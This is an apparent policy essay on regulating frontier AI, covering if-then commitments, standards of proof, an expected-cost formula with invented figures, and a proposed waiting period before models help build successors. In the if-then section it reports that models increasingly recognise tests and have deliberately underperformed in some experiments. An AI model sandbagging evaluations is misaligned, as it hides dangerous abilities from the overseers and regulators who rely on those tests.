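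Early rules may also entrench large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Casper and colleagues answer the general complaint about burdens by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on their list. But this strengthens the worry about competition, because if the leaders already do the work, the new costs fall mostly on their rivals. A better reply is to exempt small developers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a rule limited to such systems would spare most start-ups.

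### If-then commitments

Legislators who disagree about when a danger will arise may still agree on how to respond if it does. In an if-then commitment, they choose the response now, but it takes effect only if someone finds a specified capability in a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises stronger security and monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

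A legislature could write a similar rule for the hospital example. Under this rule, if people with ordinary computer skills can use a model to break into a defended test network in more than 5% of attempts, its developer must check the identity of anyone who wants to use it for hacking tasks. A sceptic who thinks no model will exceed that threshold for ten years can vote for the rule because they expect it to have little effect before then. If a model exceeds it next year, as others may expect, the safeguard starts soon after the result, without another 23 months of legislation. Bommasani's group notes that governments already use such arrangements in fiscal and disaster policy.

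The weakness of the company versions is that each company chooses its own thresholds and usually judges whether its model has crossed them. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. A law could assign that judgment to an independent body and specify what must happen if a model crosses a threshold.

A rule that takes effect only when a test detects a dangerous ability won't apply to the dangerous models that the test misses. This is a serious problem in biology, where no safe test covers the whole route to a weapon. It could get worse, because models increasingly recognise tests and have deliberately underperformed in some experiments. Regulators could instead require safeguards until tests rule the ability out, an approach Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4, but the safeguards would still be lifted if a test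 wrongly cleared a model.

The condition also needs to be public if people are to agree on it in advance. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. *AISN #79* (Hiscott and colleagues) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but did not publish it. The government can keep the test questions secret, to stop developers from training models for the test, and still publish the result that would trigger a restriction. If it doesn't publish that result, developers can't plan for the restriction, and Congress can't tell whether officials are applying the same standard to every company.

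Anthropic has proposed a commitment whose condition would be harder to define. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before "significantly more capable" models help improve future ones. Someone would have to decide how large an improvement counts as significant, and AI capability has no natural unit. The chosen test would also have to be hard enough that existing models score well below the maximum, or it could miss a large improvement.

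## Choosing a standard of proof and reaching a decision

Courts demand different amounts of proof for different decisions. A criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts, because a wrong conviction does so much damage, while a civil court usually asks only whether a claim is more likely than not. Legislators can set standards for AI rules in the same way. For example, a 15% chance that a model has a dangerous ability might justify a reporting requirement but not a ban.

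Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that organisations should set the standard of proof in advance, based on the stakes and which kind of mistake would be worse. That makes it harder to raise it after seeing the evidence. They don't suggest figures, but officials can work out a rough standard for each rule from its costs and benefits.

### When a rule is worth its cost

A rule is worth adopting if

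p > c / (r × L).

- p is the probability that the dangerous capability exists, or will exist while the rule is in force.
- L is the loss that society would suffer on average over that period if the capability exists and there is no rule. If the capability would bring a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, L is $100 billion.
- r is the fraction of that loss the rule would avert.
- c is the full cost of the rule over the same period, including paperwork, officials' salaries and useful products that arrive late or never.

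Without the rule, the expected loss is p × L. The rule removes a fraction r of that loss, so its expected benefit is p × r × L, which exceeds c whenever p exceeds c/(r × L).

Suppose L is $100 billion and p is 15%, the probability left after the negative test result in the earlier example. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Reporting rule | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (c) | $1 billion | $20 billion |
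| Fraction of the loss averted (r) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability needed | 5% | about 22% |
| Expected benefit when p is 15% | $3 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Expected benefit minus cost | $2 billion | −$6.5 billion |

The same evidence supports the reporting rule but not the prohibition. The prohibition would prevent more harm, but at 15% its cost exceeds the harm it can be expected to prevent.

A rule can pass the test without being the best one available. If new evidence raised p to 25%, the prohibition would pass with an expected net benefit of $2.5 billion, but the reporting rule would have an expected net benefit of $4 billion. The prohibition is the better choice only if p is above about 27%.

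### What the formula leaves out

Many of the losses people fear have no agreed price. An official who values a life at $10 million would count 10,000 deaths as $100 billion. Using $5 million instead would halve L, and the probability needed to justify a rule would then be 10% for the reporting rule and 44% for the prohibition. Human extinction is even harder to price, because any finite figure seems too low, and with a large enough L even a tiny probability would justify any rule that helped at all. Opponents could likewise justify rejecting a rule by putting an enormous value on the medicines it might delay. The decision would then depend on the chosen price and hardly at all on evidence about AI.

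People usually disagree about the probability too, but they can sometimes still agree on what to do. If committee members' estimates of p range from 8% to 20%, they should all accept the reporting rule and reject the prohibition. They need to argue about p only if some of their estimates are above the probability that a rule requires and others are below it.

The formula also ignores the option of waiting for better information. Suppose p is 30%, which is enough for the prohibition, but officials could first run the earlier test, which misses the ability 40% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Banning at once has an expected net benefit of $7 billion (0.3 × $90 billion − $20 billion). If officials wait and ban only after a positive result, there is an 18% chance that they correctly impose a ban and a 21.5% chance that they impose one at all. The expected net benefit is then

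0.18 × $90 billion − 0.215 × $20 billion ≈ $11.9 billion.

Waiting is better here because it usually avoids an unnecessary ban. But if more than about 30% of the harm would happen before the result came in, banning at once would be better. Besides averting harm directly, a reporting rule can supply the missing information.

Finally, the formula doesn't distinguish between reparable and permanent losses. An official who would pay twice as much to avoid permanent harm can double L. That lowers the probability needed to justify the prohibition to about 11%, so a 15% probability would be enough. Rules can also do permanent damage, since a company that closes during a two-year ban may not reopen.

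### How each side would change the inputs

| Input | What an opponent of the rule might argue | What a supporter might argue |
|---|---|---|
| p | The test networks had no defenders, and earlier warnings proved wrong. | Tests miss abilities, and developers have stronger models than the public does. |
| L | Existing law and better defences would limit the damage. | The worst harms are permanent and would cross borders. |
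| r | Criminals would switch to foreign or open-weight models. | A few companies build the strongest models, so the rule would reach most of the danger. |
| c | The rule would slow economic growth and protect large companies from competition. | The leading companies already do much of the work, and the law can exempt small ones. |

Together, these changes can greatly shift the probability required to justify the prohibition, without any claim about what AI can do. An opponent who doubles the prohibition's cost and halves L raises the required probability from 22% to 89%. A supporter who halves the cost and doubles L lowers it from 22% to under 6%.

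A committee should ask where each figure comes from. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for example, cited an estimate that generative AI would add at least $2.6 trillion a year to the economy. A rule that prevented 1% of that gain would cost $26 billion a year, but anyone citing that cost would have to explain why the rule would prevent 1% and not 0.01%.

### When the evidence disagrees

To estimate p, officials have to combine evidence that seems to conflict. For the hospital attack, the evidence is that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK institute's hardest test network every time, but the number of recorded cyber incidents has stayed flat. Counting the findings on each side would be a mistake, because the test measures ability and the incident count measures harm so far. The test deserves more weight when the question is about ability.

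Relevance to the named harm matters most. Even a carefully measured score on a mathematics benchmark is little help in judging the threat a model poses to hospital networks. An evaluator's independence and access also matter, but they often conflict. METR could read Anthropic's confidential evidence only because Anthropic allowed it to, while a university group that needs no permission sees only the public products.

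Failures also go out of date faster than successes. If a model could break into a certain network in April, later models probably can too, but a model's failure in April is weak evidence of what its successors can do in December.

Identical results can deserve different weight. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logged when doctors overruled it and kept records that an outsider could check. The other has just the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the system.

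Officials also need to trace each claim back to its data so that they don't count the same evidence twice. Suppose they start with a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3, and a study triples the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If they then read about the same study in a newspaper and triple the odds again, they will reach 75% with no new evidence.

The record should show how firm an estimate is, because an estimate of 15% based on several good tests is less likely to change than a guess of 15%. It should also include disagreement. If one adviser puts p at 5% and another at 40%, the ordinary average is 22.5%, just enough for the prohibition, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 16%, which is not enough. A committee that saw only one of these averages wouldn't know that its decision depended on the method of averaging.

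### The proposal for a waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law to stop developers from using a much stronger new model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

#### The capability at issue

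The wait is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without people intervening or understanding the process. More broadly, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded the proposal, that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that their work on preventing risks can keep up. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

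An official could test the claim that within the next 18 months, frontier models will speed up AI research so much that developers can't make each model safe before it helps build the next.

#### Evidence about the capability

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed supports the claim, as does OpenAI's data on the research tasks its agents complete. The agents' poor research judgment counts against it. Amodei also accepts that models can't yet build their successors on their own, though he thinks they may soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

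All of this evidence is recent and relevant, but there is less of it than there seems to be. The Straits Times also reports METR's finding, so the two sources count as one finding. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Because the companies share interests, their appeals are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

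#### How much time the wait would buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In the group's forecasting model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. They also depend on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

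Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's. If that forecasting model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both estimates are wrong.

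Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. On Häggström's optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, since Gould and Bostock put the effect of a 14-day wait at 37 days.

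The value of r depends on what developers would do with the extra time. A 60-day wait would let evaluators run longer tests, since it contains about 43 weekdays and METR had only ten business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues. This is some evidence that a company can use a delay well, but the number of fixes doesn't show how serious the issues were.

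Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in his September essay.

#### What the wait would cost

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's remark that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that made all of these companies wait would reduce the disadvantage of delaying, because none would fall behind the others.

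A US rule imposing a two-month delay would not bind Chinese developers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed US models in mid-2026. The delay would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead or two-thirds of a three-month one. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

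David Sacks had already argued in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). If they would all wait voluntarily, a law would add cost and very little safety. But Anthropic chose 14 days when its own chief executive recommends at least 60, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

#### Can anyone enforce it?

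Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new rules. He asks whether a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training software is engaged in self-improvement, and is unsure what a ban on self-improvement would prohibit without a clear definition of the term. He considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because the public lacks a laboratory's research tools and may not discover what a model could do with them.

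annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids the problem of defining self-improvement by blocking all internal use except safety testing. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and the wait would run from that day. It would start at ten days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could make exceptions in emergencies. An inspector could check this more easily than Amodei's version, but it would cost more because it would also stop staff from using the model for harmless work. Somebody would still have to decide which models are enough of an advance to be covered.

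#### What is missing, and what would lead to yes or no

Officials lack comparable assessments of other developers and the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. They also have no measurement of how much harm two extra months would prevent, and they may not know what the government already requires. In October, the White House had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Anthropic's experiment could provide some of the missing evidence if the company published what it found during each 14-day wait and how much its research slowed.

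Suppose two officials read the same evidence and agree that p is 30% and L is $1 trillion. These figures are invented too:

| | Official who says yes | Official who says no |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the wait (c) | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Fraction of the loss averted (r) | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Probability needed | 10% | 50% |

The official who says yes thinks that longer testing would catch some dangerous models and that the lead over China is closer to eight months. The one who says no thinks that the lead is closer to three months and that research would continue almost as fast with the previous model. They agree about AI's abilities, so another capability test would lead them to the same decision only if it moved p below 10% or above 50%. Evidence about what testers find during a wait would help them more.

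Some people's inputs would lead to the same answer whatever the value of p. For example, an official might conclude that the wait would increase the expected loss because they believe it would let a less careful developer take the lead. In that case r is negative, and no value of p could justify the rule.

### Writing the decision down

Whichever way officials decide, they should leave a record that their successors can check. Prabhakar and colleagues offer a useful model in their method for comparing countries' AI policies, which records how they searched for sources, what evidence was missing and the date when they stopped collecting it. A record of a decision on the waiting period might look like this:

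| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Before July 2028, frontier models will speed up AI research so much that developers can't make each model safe before it helps build the next. |
| Evidence and dates | METR's assessment of Anthropic (evidence to 29 October 2026), OpenAI's task data (October 2026) and the AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay (December 2026, one model). METR's redacted evidence is missing. |
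| Estimates and dissent | Each official's figures for p, c, r and L, with reasons. |
| Finding that would reverse a yes | After a year, the longer waits have revealed no serious problem that two weeks of testing would have missed. |
| Finding that would reverse a no | A developer's model produces a stronger successor with no help from researchers. |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2028 |
| Review trigger | A developer reports that its agents complete 80% of the four- to eight-hour research tasks it gives them, up from 35% at OpenAI in October 2026. |

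A rule with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it. A decision not to regulate can also have an expiry date, after which the committee has to look at the evidence again. The date should depend on how quickly the evidence becomes outdated. If time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, a list of what models couldn't do in December 2026 will be of little use 18 months later. But a very early expiry date can waste the effort of setting up a rule, and it lets opponents end the rule by blocking the renewal vote.

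A review trigger covers changes that happen before the decision expires. It obliges officials to reconsider the decision but, unlike an if-then commitment, doesn't fix their response in advance. Somebody has to notice when the trigger is met, so the 80% trigger would work only if developers had to report that figure under a common definition. The decision should also name the office that will watch for the trigger and set a deadline, such as 30 days, for that office to reopen the case.
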